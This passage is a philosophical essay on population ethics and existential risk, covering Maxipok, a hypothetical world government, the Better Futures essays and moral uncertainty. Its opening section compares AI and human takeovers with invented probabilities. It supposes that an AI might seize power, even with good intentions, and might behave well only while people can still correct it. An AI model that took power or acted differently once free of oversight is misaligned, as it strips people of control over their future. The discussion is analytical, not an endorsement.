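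But people and AIs don't gain power at random, so learning that a takeover has happened changes what we should expect of the ruler. A well-trained AI would rarely seize the world, so an AI that has done so has probably turned out badly. Ambitious and ruthless people are also more likely than others to attempt a coup, but many fairly ordinary people might accept absolute power if offered it. The invented figures below show how this selection effect can reverse the comparison.

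| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of bad values before any takeover | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of seizing power if its values are bad | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of seizing power if its values are good | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of bad values after a takeover | 85% | 63% |

For the AI, the last figure is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

The AI starts out as the safer choice but ends up as the worse one. If well-meaning AI systems seized power 10% of the time, perhaps to prevent something they thought worse, an AI that took over would have only a 36% chance of having bad values, and would again be the better ruler. The answer depends on how often a well-meaning system would take over, which is much harder to observe than how polite it is.

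One can also question the starting figures. An AI that behaves well while people can correct it may behave differently once they cannot. The same is true of people, but there are many historical examples of what they do with great power.

A human dictator and an AI could also have different kinds of bad values. A selfish human ruler still knows what pleasure and friendship are, and probably wants some other people around. Someone who owned the whole world could give billions of people good lives while giving up little. An AI with strange goals might have no use for such lives. But human rulers can also be vengeful or enjoy cruelty, so they might cause suffering that an indifferent AI would have no reason to cause. On the total view, the ruler's generosity could matter most because so many good lives depend on it. On negative utilitarianism and the asymmetric view, the danger of cruelty matters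 more, although an indifferent AI that used pain to control its workers could be worse than a sadist with fewer victims.

Greenblatt's case for human control is also much weaker when only one human has it. He expects a generous minority to buy computing power from everyone else, but under a dictatorship there may be nobody to trade with. In the model with a thousand sets of human values, suppose the ruler holds one set, picked at random. Your values still have an expected share of a thousandth, but there is now a 99.9% chance that they have no influence. The damage could be greater if the regime could make its values and institutions permanent.

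### What would remain in dispute under a shared axiology

The questions about consciousness, welfare and motives would all remain if everyone accepted the total view, but some would stop mattering under the asymmetric view.

| Question | If everyone held the total view | If everyone held the asymmetric view |
|---|---|---|
| Would AI minds be conscious, and how would they fare? | Open, and could make replacement nearly as good as Good or worse than an empty world | Open, but matters only if some of them would suffer |
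| Would humans or AI systems create more happy minds? | Open, and probably decisive | Irrelevant |
| Would a human ruler be crueller than an AI? | Open, but numbers of good lives could matter more | Open, and often decisive |
| How much risk should existing people accept for longer lives? | Minor if a large later population is at stake | Important, and decisive if no later lives would be bad |

A shared axiology would settle some disputes. A painless killing followed by a happy AI civilisation is better than one followed by nothing if and only if new good lives have value. The first outcome is better by 8 × 10¹³ units on the total view, but the two are equal on the asymmetric view, so people who hold these views would disagree even if they agreed on every fact about the machines.

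Population size can also decide which dictator is worse. Suppose one dictator keeps the later population down to 10¹⁰ people, all at level 80, while another lets 10¹² people live at level 2, and people alive today fare the same under both. The second regime is better on the total view, with 2 × 10¹² units from later lives against 8 × 10¹¹. The first is better on the critical-level view and on the average view, where the averages are 16.3 and 2.7. The two regimes tie on negative utilitarianism and the asymmetric view. These verdicts differ even though the predictions about what each dictator would do are the same for all five theories.

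## Lower extinction risk at the price of a permanently worse society

A regime can make the whole future worse without being bad enough to count as a catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups could kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons, and there is a 1% chance that one does so within the century. Forming a strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control. The future would be 5% less valuable at every point from then on.

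Let V be the value of the future without the government, and let extinction have value 0. The expected values are

Without the government: 0.99 × V + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 × V

With the government: 1 × 0.95 × V = 0.95 × V

Forming the government therefore loses 4% of V. It would be worthwhile if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%, or if the government collapsed before a fifth of the future's value was at stake, since the loss it caused would then be less than 1% of V.

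### What a loss of 5% could consist of

MacAskill and Assadi stipulate the 5% loss. Suppose that the future would otherwise be Good, and that people alive today fare equally well with or without the government unless terrorists kill them. On the total view, 5% of Good is 4 × 10¹² units. The government could cause that loss by lowering every later life from 80 to 76, by preventing 5 × 10¹⁰ people from being born, or by leaving 2.2 × 10¹⁰ people at −100 and everyone else at 80. The table shows which choice is better on each theory.

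| Effect of the government | Total view | Critical level 5 | Average view | Negative utilitarianism | Asymmetric person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every later life at 76 | No government | No government | No government | Tie | Government |
| 5% fewer later people | No government | No government | Government | Tie | Government |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁰ people at −100 | No government | No government | No government | No government | No government |

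On the average view, a 1% risk of extinction lowers the expected value from 73.6 to 73.0. Having 5% fewer people lowers it only to 73.3, so the government is the better choice. Negative utilitarianism gives no weight to extinction or to lost happiness, so only the victims in the last row matter.

On the asymmetric view, killing everyone alive today would be a loss of 4 × 10¹⁰ units, as in the last section, so a 1% risk of it is an expected loss of 4 × 10⁸. Avoiding that loss is enough to justify the government in the first two rows, but the harm to the victims in the third row is more than 5,000 times as large. The government would be the worse choice in the first two rows too if it took away 5% of the remaining lifetime welfare of people alive today.

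The critical-level view agrees with the total view here because lives at 80 are far above the critical level. If later lives were at 6, a 5% fall, to 5.7, would remove 30% of the future's value on the critical-level view. A government that removed a 10% risk of extinction would then be worth forming on the total view but not on the critical-level view. Giving suffering extra weight has a similar effect. MacAskill estimates in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that bads should count roughly four to ten times as much as goods once we allow for moral uncertainty. With those weights, counting the victims in the last row lowers the value of Good by 13% to 30%. On the Saturation View, the loss of diversity could matter even if nobody were less happy.

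Other person-affecting views reject the government even in the first row. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defended one in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), an online discussion. He thinks it is not good to create people for their own sake, but that if people are going to exist, it matters how well they live. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist, so we can't make those particular people better off. St Jules replied that on "wide" person-affecting views, if Alice would have a better life than Bob, it is better for Alice to exist than Bob, though not necessarily better than for neither to exist. On such a view, the fall from 80 to 76 is a loss of 4 × 10¹² units, 10,000 times the loss from the extinction risk.

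Andreas Mogensen argued in the same discussion that no ranking of outcomes should treat new happy lives as neutral. His example involves four possible people, here called Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | does not exist | does not exist |
| B | 5 | does not exist | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | does not exist |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | does not exist |

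B and C are equally good, because each has three people at the same welfare levels. D is at least as good as C, because the same people exist and their total welfare is the same. But if Cara's happy life is neutral, D is no better than A, and so B is no better than A. Having two happy people instead of a miserable one would then be no improvement, which Mogensen finds absurd. The simple formula for the asymmetric view avoids this conclusion only by ranking D below C, because it leaves out Cara's happiness.

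### Maxipok

Under Bostrom's Maxipok principle, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe here means a drastic loss of potential. A 5% loss is not drastic, so Maxipok implies choosing the world government.

Bostrom presented the principle as a rule of thumb, and one reader complained that a rule of thumb can't be false. On this view, the test is how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi give a version that is precise enough to be false, in which any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe whenever the long-term stakes are highest. For instance, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible impact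 through preventing catastrophe.

To separate the two kinds of impact, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for a baseline in which we waste the time or money. Then

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by changing how good the future is without one. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the result is

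(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

The formula gives every catastrophe a value of 0, so it can't rank one catastrophe against another. An action that turned Torment into Empty would have no impact by this measure, even though Empty is better than Torment on all five axiologies.

Maxipok would be sound if the second term were always negligible. MacAskill and Assadi trace this idea to an assumption they call Dichotomy, under which the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever we do. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad ones.

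MacAskill and Assadi also assume that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters, because otherwise futures worth 95 and 100 could both belong to the good cluster. In practice, the differences would have to be tiny. A project that lowers extinction risk by one part in 10,000 gains 0.01% of the future's value, so a certain improvement of 0.02% within the good cluster would be worth more.

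### Whether good societies converge

One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation above some ethical threshold will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. A society that now has 1% of the possible value would then eventually reach 90% or more.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

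A more economic version of the argument relies on wealth. Suppose spending x on yourself gives you a benefit of ln(x), while spending y on doing good gives you 0.001 × y. You would stop spending more on yourself at 1,000 units, because beyond that each extra unit benefits you more if you spend it on doing good. With a million units, you would spend 99.9% of them on doing good, even though you care about it only weakly. Very rich future people might do the same.

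But some selfish desires also grow with wealth, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People who compete to be the richest can use up any amount of wealth. Those who spend their fortunes on moral aims may have the wrong aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

One reader answered that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share what they know. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for people with fixed aims. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make them agree. So the argument depends on how many of the people in charge will want to do whatever is right, and a dictator can stay in power without either kind of motive.

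### Whether value has an upper limit

Dichotomy could also be true if there were a limit to how good the future can be and most surviving civilisations came close to it. On bounded total utilitarianism,

Value = f(total welfare)

where f always rises but never exceeds some limit, like the function tanh. Suppose total welfare would be 3 on the scale used by tanh. The future's value is then 0.995, and 5% less welfare reduces it only to 0.993. A 1% risk of extinction costs about 0.010, so the world government is worth forming after all.

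The idea of a limit has some intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They cannot think of any future so good that a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would be better than a guarantee of this utopia.

But the limit must be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, and high enough that the world is not near it already, because survival would then add little value. As with the Saturation View, the value of what we do today also depends on how well distant aliens' lives went. If the background population is large enough, our choices affect only a small, almost straight part of the value curve, so a bounded theory behaves much like an unbounded one.

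A limit on badness is harder to believe in. Suppose the solar system is about to fill with beings in excruciating pain, and a new technology would either painlessly end civilisation before this happens or make the suffering population ten times as large. If a population ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the larger population is below 10%. This threshold seems at least fairly plausible, and we could repeat the comparison with any larger population.

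If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, following Maxipok may be exactly the wrong choice. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia in one of them is already close to the upper limit, using all of them to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of that outcome exceeded roughly one in 10²².

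One reader doubted that a future could contain vast numbers of people with lives below 0, because people can usually end their lives if they would rather die. The reader made an exception for suffering created as a threat. But animals, prisoners and minds running on someone else's computer may also be unable to end their lives. In any case, putting the chance of such a future below one in 10²² would require extraordinary confidence.

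### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that one way of using matter and energy may produce vastly more value than nearly all the others people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of that use "valorium". A civilisation that made it would have an enormously good future, and any other would have a future worth almost nothing by comparison. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a limit.

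Some evidence suggests that experiences differ this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best.

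But human experience may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may explain why evolution made terrible pain easier to produce than great joy. Minds with a different history might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the whole claim.

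Even if it is true, different groups may control different parts of space. If people who want valorium control 30% of all resources and nobody else produces much of value or disvalue, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible. A reader replied that with a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good. This would follow only if the groups chose independently. A constitution imposed on all of them, or the rules for dividing up space, could still change the average.

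Another reader defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most permanent mistakes a civilisation could make would destroy over 90% of its value and so be existential catastrophes. If so, following Maxipok would usually be a good choice, despite exceptions like the world government. The same reader pointed out that even if better actions exist in principle, people who look for them may not do better than people who follow Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi make a strong case against the claim that only existential risk matters, but a much weaker one against using Maxipok as a rule of thumb.

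### Whether smaller changes last

Maxipok could also be right if only catastrophes have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who believes this should focus on the survival of civilisation, not on existential risk in general. AI systems that killed everyone might continue civilisation, so AI alignment would lose much of its priority.

They also think values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check their goals against stored originals. Distance might also make star systems so easy to defend that the first division of space would never change. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as this kind of permanence. Another critic suggested that new evidence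 could change what an AI's goals mean in practice, even if the goals themselves stayed the same. The case against the world government depends on this dispute, since a regime that lasted only a few centuries of a very long future would take away almost none of that future's value.

### The Better Futures essays

The Better Futures essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, go further and claim that improving the futures in which we survive could matter more than survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses the approximation

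Expected value = S × F

where S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that failing to survive includes anything that traps us in a future of almost no value, not only extinction.

MacAskill suggests that S is above 80% and F below 10% of the best feasible future. Taking those figures exactly, eliminating every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival. In general, the ratio is

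S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F)

and it rises to 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and to 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%.

These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may not be able to do much to improve F, and he claims only that improving F and preventing extinction have roughly similar priority. He expects work on F to be more neglected, since almost everyone wants to avoid being killed but few people think about how to divide distant galaxies. A world that only just escapes extinction is also likely to be badly run, so saving it may be worth less than saving the average surviving world.

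The result also depends on F being low. If value has a low upper limit and F is 90%, the ratio falls to 0.44 with the same S, and survival becomes the larger problem.

### Measuring futures by gambles with extinction

MacAskill usually defines amounts of value, such as "10% as good," by gambles. A future is 10% as good as the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. If value rises in proportion to population, then a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction, is better than the smaller utopia for certain. He finds this problematic, but thinks that theories on which value grows more slowly also have serious problems.

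On this scale, saying that the world government reduces the future's value by 5% means that living under it is exactly as bad as running a 5% risk of extinction. The calculation is therefore less informative than it looks, because the 5% figure already implies that a 1% risk of extinction is better than the government. Someone who thinks the government is the lesser evil should dispute that figure rather than the arithmetic.

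The scale also requires ranking extinction against every other future. The critical-range view with levels from 0 to 5 doesn't rank Crowded against extinction. At a critical level of 0, Crowded is worth 10¹⁵, while a gamble that gives Good with probability p and Empty otherwise is worth at most 8 × 10¹³. At a level of 5, Crowded is worth −4 × 10¹⁵ and the gamble is worth at least 0. So neither is better than the other for any p from 0 to 1, and Crowded can't be placed on the scale, even approximately.

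The value of a better future can be a range instead of a single number. If the world government lowers everyone's welfare from 80 to 76, the future keeps between 94.7% and 95% of its value, depending on the critical level. If it lowers everyone's welfare from 6 to 5.7, the future keeps between 70% and 95%. In the second case, refusing the government is still better when the extinction risk is 1%, but neither choice would be better if the risk were 10%.

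This scale does not work for negative utilitarians, because they consider Good and Empty equally good. Every gamble between the two therefore has the same value, and any future with terrible lives is worse than all of these gambles. A negative utilitarian could instead measure harm with gambles between Empty and Torment. The world government with 2.2 × 10¹⁰ victims would then be 22 times as bad as Torment, but it would be meaningless to say that it loses 5% of the future.

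### Never building superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called this a commitment every leading AI company should be willing to make.

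Altman and Brockman would accept never building superintelligence if people couldn't keep control of it, but in the same statement they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman added that these limits "can increase over time" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

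Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. If humanity couldn't reach maturity without superintelligence, never building it would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a loss of control that ruined the future. Under maxipok, there would be no reason to prefer one to the other, but Altman and Brockman clearly have a preference.

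Whether they are right depends partly on the axiology. Suppose that without superintelligence people build the common-sense utopia but never leave the solar system. On the total view, this would have about one part in 10²² of the value of equally happy societies around every star within reach. If losing control of an AI could not turn out worse than extinction, even a one in 10²¹ chance that the AI would create those societies would make building it the better choice. But if value has a low upper limit, the utopia is close to the best possible future, and there is little reason to gamble. On negative utilitarianism, stagnation is better if AI would probably create more suffering than it prevented. On the asymmetric view, stagnation would deny people alive today the much longer lives in Bostrom's calculation, but it would also avoid the risk that an AI kills them or creates miserable minds.

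Altman and Brockman may also have had something other than welfare in mind. Someone could value human control for its own sake, or believe that no company has the right to give it up on everyone else's behalf. The second belief is about what a company may do, not which future is better, so someone could hold it and still agree with Bostrom that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe.

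## Choosing with credence divided among axiologies

Whether to give up superintelligence permanently, or to accept a slightly worse society in return for safety, depends on which axiology is true, and every axiology faces serious objections. Someone who cannot decide which is true can still divide their credence, or degree of confidence, among them, for example by putting 60% on the average view and 40% on the total view.

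One rule for choosing in this position is to maximise expected moral value, which is the value of an option averaged over axiologies, each weighted by one's credence in it:

Expected moral value = sum of p × V over all axiologies

Here p is the credence in an axiology and V is the option's value on that axiology. Greaves and Ord find the rule very plausible because it treats doubt about values like any other doubt. People lock a bicycle even if theft is unlikely on any given day, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bicycle. Similarly, a theory that is probably false can determine the choice if far more is at stake on that theory than on its rivals.

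### Putting theories on one scale

The rule adds up values from different theories, so those values need a common unit. Greaves and Ord show the difficulty with two small populations. A has 4 people at level 50 and B has 16 people at level 25. The average view ranks A higher, by 50 to 25, and the total view ranks B higher, by 400 to 200. With a credence of one half in each, the expected moral value of B minus that of A seems to be

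½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

so B is the better choice. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million, which leaves its ranking unchanged, turns the same sum into about −12.5 million and favours A. The verdict changes as soon as the multiplier exceeds 8, and neither theory contains anything that fixes the multiplier. Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between theories are meaningless. If they are right, nobody can use the rule.

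Greaves and Ord describe several ways to answer them, one of which is to look for cases where the theories agree. The total view and a theory that counts only existing people agree about the benefit of making an existing person healthier, so it is natural to give that benefit the same value on both theories and let them differ only about everyone else.

A structural method compares theories using only the pattern of the values they assign. For example, it might rescale each theory so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on all of them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue against treating this as the true scale. They compare a theory that counts only human welfare with one that also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If the gap between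 this world and an empty one is made equal on both, 100 humans are worth 100 on the first theory and only 20 on the second. Yet someone who comes to believe that animals matter has no reason to think that people matter less.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer a universal scale. On such a scale, an average view on which everything matters a million times as much is a different theory from the ordinary average view, even though both rank all populations and gambles alike. Finding the right multiplier then means deciding how much credence each version deserves. A universal scale makes comparisons between theories meaningful but doesn't determine those credences. Greaves and Ord also mention a subjectivist position, on which everyone must choose some scale but many scales are reasonable.

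### Three cases with growing populations

Greaves and Ord's main result holds for any of these scales, provided the scale stays fixed as populations grow. They divide credence among the total view, the average view, two variable value theories and two person-affecting theories. One person-affecting theory counts only past and present people, and the other counts only people who will exist whatever one chooses.

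The first case adds one person whose life is worth living but whose welfare is below the average. On the total view, the gain is that person's welfare, however many others exist. On the average view and the variable value theories, the addition is a loss, which shrinks towards 0 as the population grows. On the person-affecting theories, it makes the outcome neither better nor worse. So for any credence in the total view above 0, the addition increases expected moral value if the population is large enough.

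Someone who divides their credence between the total and average views should be more willing to accept below-average additions as the population grows. Many people expect the opposite, and variable value theories appeal to those who think that such additions are good in a small population and bad in a large one.

In the second case, an action makes the present generation slightly better off but adds a small chance of extinction. On the total view, the expected loss is that chance multiplied by the total welfare of everyone who would have lived later, which has no upper limit. On each of the other theories, any advantage of taking the risk stays below some limit, however large the future population would have been.

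The third case concerns settlements on other planets, which require a sacrifice from people alive at the time. Under the person-affecting theories, only the sacrifice matters, and under the average view, whether the project is good or bad depends on how well the settlers live. Only the total view's stakes grow without limit as the number of settlements increases, so with enough settlements the total view determines the choice.

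### Whether real numbers are large enough

A result about ever larger populations might never matter in practice, so Greaves and Ord make some estimates. They divide credence between the total view and a person-affecting theory, and give a benefit to an existing person the same value under both theories.

For extinction, they suppose that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so the expected gain is 10,000/100,000, or a tenth of one generation's welfare, which is a hundred times the loss. After subtracting that loss, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting theory opposes it. The sacrifice is worthwhile if credence in the total view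 is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting theory.

For settlement, they suppose that 100,000 planets each support a tenth of the Earth's population for 200,000 years, at half the quality of life, and that the project lowers the welfare of people on Earth by a tenth for a century. The net gain on the total view is then a hundred million times the loss on the person-affecting theory. With only ten settlements, each lasting 1,000 years, the ratio falls to about 49, so a credence of about 2% in the total view would still be enough to support settlement.

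The result for extinction is more sensitive to the assumed figures. If humanity could expect only 10,000 more years, the gain would equal the loss, and the sacrifice would be neither better nor worse even on the total view. Greaves and Ord regard a million years as conservative, since even a small chance of surviving for hundreds of millions of years greatly raises the expected figure. They find that the total view can still dominate on structural scales, which are meant to give theories equal influence, but only in some versions and under more complicated conditions.

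### Empty against Crowded

The choice between Empty and Crowded divides the total view from the average view, so the two need a common scale. Suppose they agree on the value of one extra unit of welfare for one person in the Common past, with nobody living afterwards. That unit adds 1 on the total view but raises the average by only 10⁻¹¹, so we multiply the average view's values by 10¹¹. Crowded is better than Empty by 10¹⁵ on the total view. On the average view it is worse by about 9 × 10¹¹, since the average falls from 10 to about 1. With credence p in the total view and the rest in the average view, Crowded has the higher expected moral value if

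p × 10¹⁵ > (1 − p) × 9 × 10¹¹

This is true once p exceeds about 0.09%. Someone who is 99.9% sure that extinction would be better than Crowded should therefore prefer Crowded. If Crowded had ten times as many people, a credence of about 0.009% in the total view would be enough, because the total view's stakes would be ten times as large and the average could hardly fall further.

But this figure depends on how many people exist when the extra unit is gained. If the same person gained it in Crowded, where 10¹⁵ others also live, it would raise the average by only about 10⁻¹⁵, and we would have to multiply the average view's values by 10¹⁵ instead.

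| Number of people in the world where the theories agree on one unit | Credence in the total view needed to favour Crowded |
|---|---|
| 1 | about one in 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹¹, as in Empty | 0.09% |
| about 10¹⁵, as in Crowded | 90% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | all but about one part in 10⁸⁶ |

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the first and last of these worlds to show how easily the scale can favour one view. In almost every real decision, the total view prevails if the scale is set in a world of one person, while the average view prevails if it is set in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

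They also discuss Brian Hedden's example in which the population could rise from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halved. If one unit of total welfare counts the same as one unit of average welfare, only someone more than 99.9999999% sure of the average view should refuse the change. Hedden thinks this is crazy. But his scale makes the two theories agree on the value of a unit of welfare in a world of one person. If they agreed instead on the value of a unit for one of the original 6 billion people, a credence of two thirds in the average view would be enough to refuse.

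Greaves and Ord's theorem still holds despite this point because they keep the scale fixed. Someone who reset the scale in each larger version of Crowded would need a credence of about 90% in the total view, no matter how many people it contained. Setting the scale in Empty is attractive because the Common past exists in both futures, but since that includes Crowded, this doesn't rule out setting the scale there instead.

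### The effective critical level

Under every critical-level view, including the total view, the stakes grow in proportion to the population. Strictly speaking, then, a mixture of critical-level views dominates in Greaves and Ord's cases. If these views agree on the value of a unit of welfare, their combined effect is exactly the same as that of a single view whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, a credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level c has the same effect as a credence of 50% in a view with critical level c/5.

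With credence r in a critical level of 5 and the rest in the total view, the effective critical level is 5 × r. The lives in Crowded are at level 1, so Crowded and Empty tie when r is 20%:

0.8 × 10¹⁵ + 0.2 × (−4 × 10¹⁵) = 0

A higher credence in the critical-level view makes Empty the better choice. Good overtakes Crowded at a slightly lower credence, about 18.4%, where the effective level is 0.92. Between 18.4% and 20%, the ranking is Good, Crowded, Empty, which none of the five axiologies gives on its own. But the range is so narrow that this ranking is little more than a coincidence of the model's numbers.

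A small credence in critical-level views can also matter far more than a large one in the average view. Suppose someone has 94% credence in the average view, 5% in the total view and 1% in a critical level of 5. On the scale set in Empty, the last two contribute

0.05 × 10¹⁵ − 0.01 × 4 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹³

in favour of Crowded, and the average view subtracts less than a tenth of that. Moving a single percentage point from the average view to the critical-level view would reverse the choice. The ratio between two theories that this person considers very unlikely decides the matter.

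Greaves and Ord expect critical levels to make little difference to real decisions about extinction and settlement, because they assume that future people will live well above the effective level. This assumption is much less likely to hold for a permanent dictatorship whose subjects have lives barely worth living.

### Suffering-focused theories

A theory can outweigh the total view in these cases only if it counts against the total view's choice by an amount that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any plausible axiology other than a critical-level view meets this condition. But their list doesn't include negative utilitarianism or the asymmetric view, and both meet it whenever a fixed share of future people would have bad lives.

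Someone choosing between Mixed and Empty might divide their credence between the total view and negative utilitarianism. The two theories agree about how bad a life at −100 is, so they have a natural common scale. Mixed is worth 9 × 10¹⁴ on the total view and −10¹⁴ on negative utilitarianism, so it has a higher expected moral value than Empty if credence in the total view exceeds 10%. Multiplying the number of people of each kind in Mixed by a thousand would not change this threshold, because both theories' stakes would also be a thousand times as large.

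In the flawed version of Good, where 1% of a trillion people live at −100, the stakes are 7.82 × 10¹³ on the total view and 10¹² on negative utilitarianism. A credence of about 1.3% in the total view is therefore enough to favour this future over Empty. The required credence depends on the share of terrible lives, not on the size of the population.

### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion refutes the method

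If someone is uncertain only between the total and average views, maximizing expected moral value brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. On the scale set in Empty, Crowded has a higher expected moral value than Good once credence in the total view exceeds about 0.8%. For any credence above 0, a large enough population at level 1 would give the same result. Adding critical-level views only raises the level that lives must exceed for this to happen. With credence split evenly between the total view and a critical level of 5, the effective level is 2.5, and 10¹⁵ lives at level 3 are more than six times as valuable as Good. Greaves and Ord call this result the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion.

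They think this conclusion is somewhat easier to accept than the original. Even if Good is better than Crowded, most theories that rank it higher imply that it is only modestly better, while the total view implies that Crowded is enormously better. Choosing Crowded can therefore make sense even for someone who thinks Good is probably better, because it avoids the larger possible mistake. But they still expect many people to find the conclusion repugnant.

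Greaves and Ord also accept that some results of this kind count against the method. A tiny credence that burning cats for fun is wonderful shouldn't guide anyone who is almost certain that it is terrible. They compare such cases with Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use secret powers to provide any reward the wallet's owner names. If there is some chance that the stranger is honest, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Few people would conclude from this case that they should stop insuring their houses, although insurance also guards against unlikely events with high stakes. A sensible correction would therefore change the rule only for tiny probabilities.

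Greaves and Ord think their realistic cases are more like buying insurance than like Pascal's mugging. An honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view or some critical-level view, and few people are horrified by the advice to reduce extinction risk. The Repugnant Conclusion is closer to the mugging because it follows from any nonzero credence in the total view.

In the model, a credence of only 0.8% in the total view is enough to rank Crowded above Good. Someone with 20% credence in that view who finds the ranking repugnant can't attribute it to tiny probabilities. To avoid it, they would have to change the scale, move some credence to critical-level views or give up the method more generally. Greaves and Ord regard the last option as reasonable too, although it means treating uncertainty about values differently from uncertainty about facts.

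### Theories with extreme stakes

The total view dominates because its stakes grow with the population, but some theories could dominate almost any decision. On a universal scale, someone might have 50% credence in the total view, 49% in the ordinary average view and 1% in an average view on which everything matters a million times as much. With the scale set in Empty, the last theory contributes 9 × 10¹⁵ against Crowded and the total view only 5 × 10¹⁴ in its favour, so Empty is the better choice. Greaves and Ord suggest having very little credence in such "hysterical" theories. In this example, the credence would have to be below about 0.06% for Crowded to be the better choice.

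Lexical views can have infinite stakes. Suppose the total view and lexical threshold negative utilitarianism agree about the value of a life at level 1. A terrible life is then infinitely bad on the threshold view, so any credence in that view makes Mixed worse than Empty. If someone also has credence in Lexical Totalism, on which excellent lives have infinite value by comparison, the expected moral value of the flawed version of Good is undefined, because it includes both plus and minus infinity.

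MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the same problem using the example of a man who could save ten people by lying, but who gives a little credence to a theory that forbids lying absolutely. They mainly reply that infinite stakes are a problem for ordinary uncertainty too, since nobody can completely rule out an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves the problem in that case should also solve it for moral uncertainty.

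Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this reply. The possibility that the mugger is lying explains his behaviour much better than the story about his powers does. But a theory on which everything matters a million times as much is just as simple as the original, so it is harder to justify giving it almost no credence.

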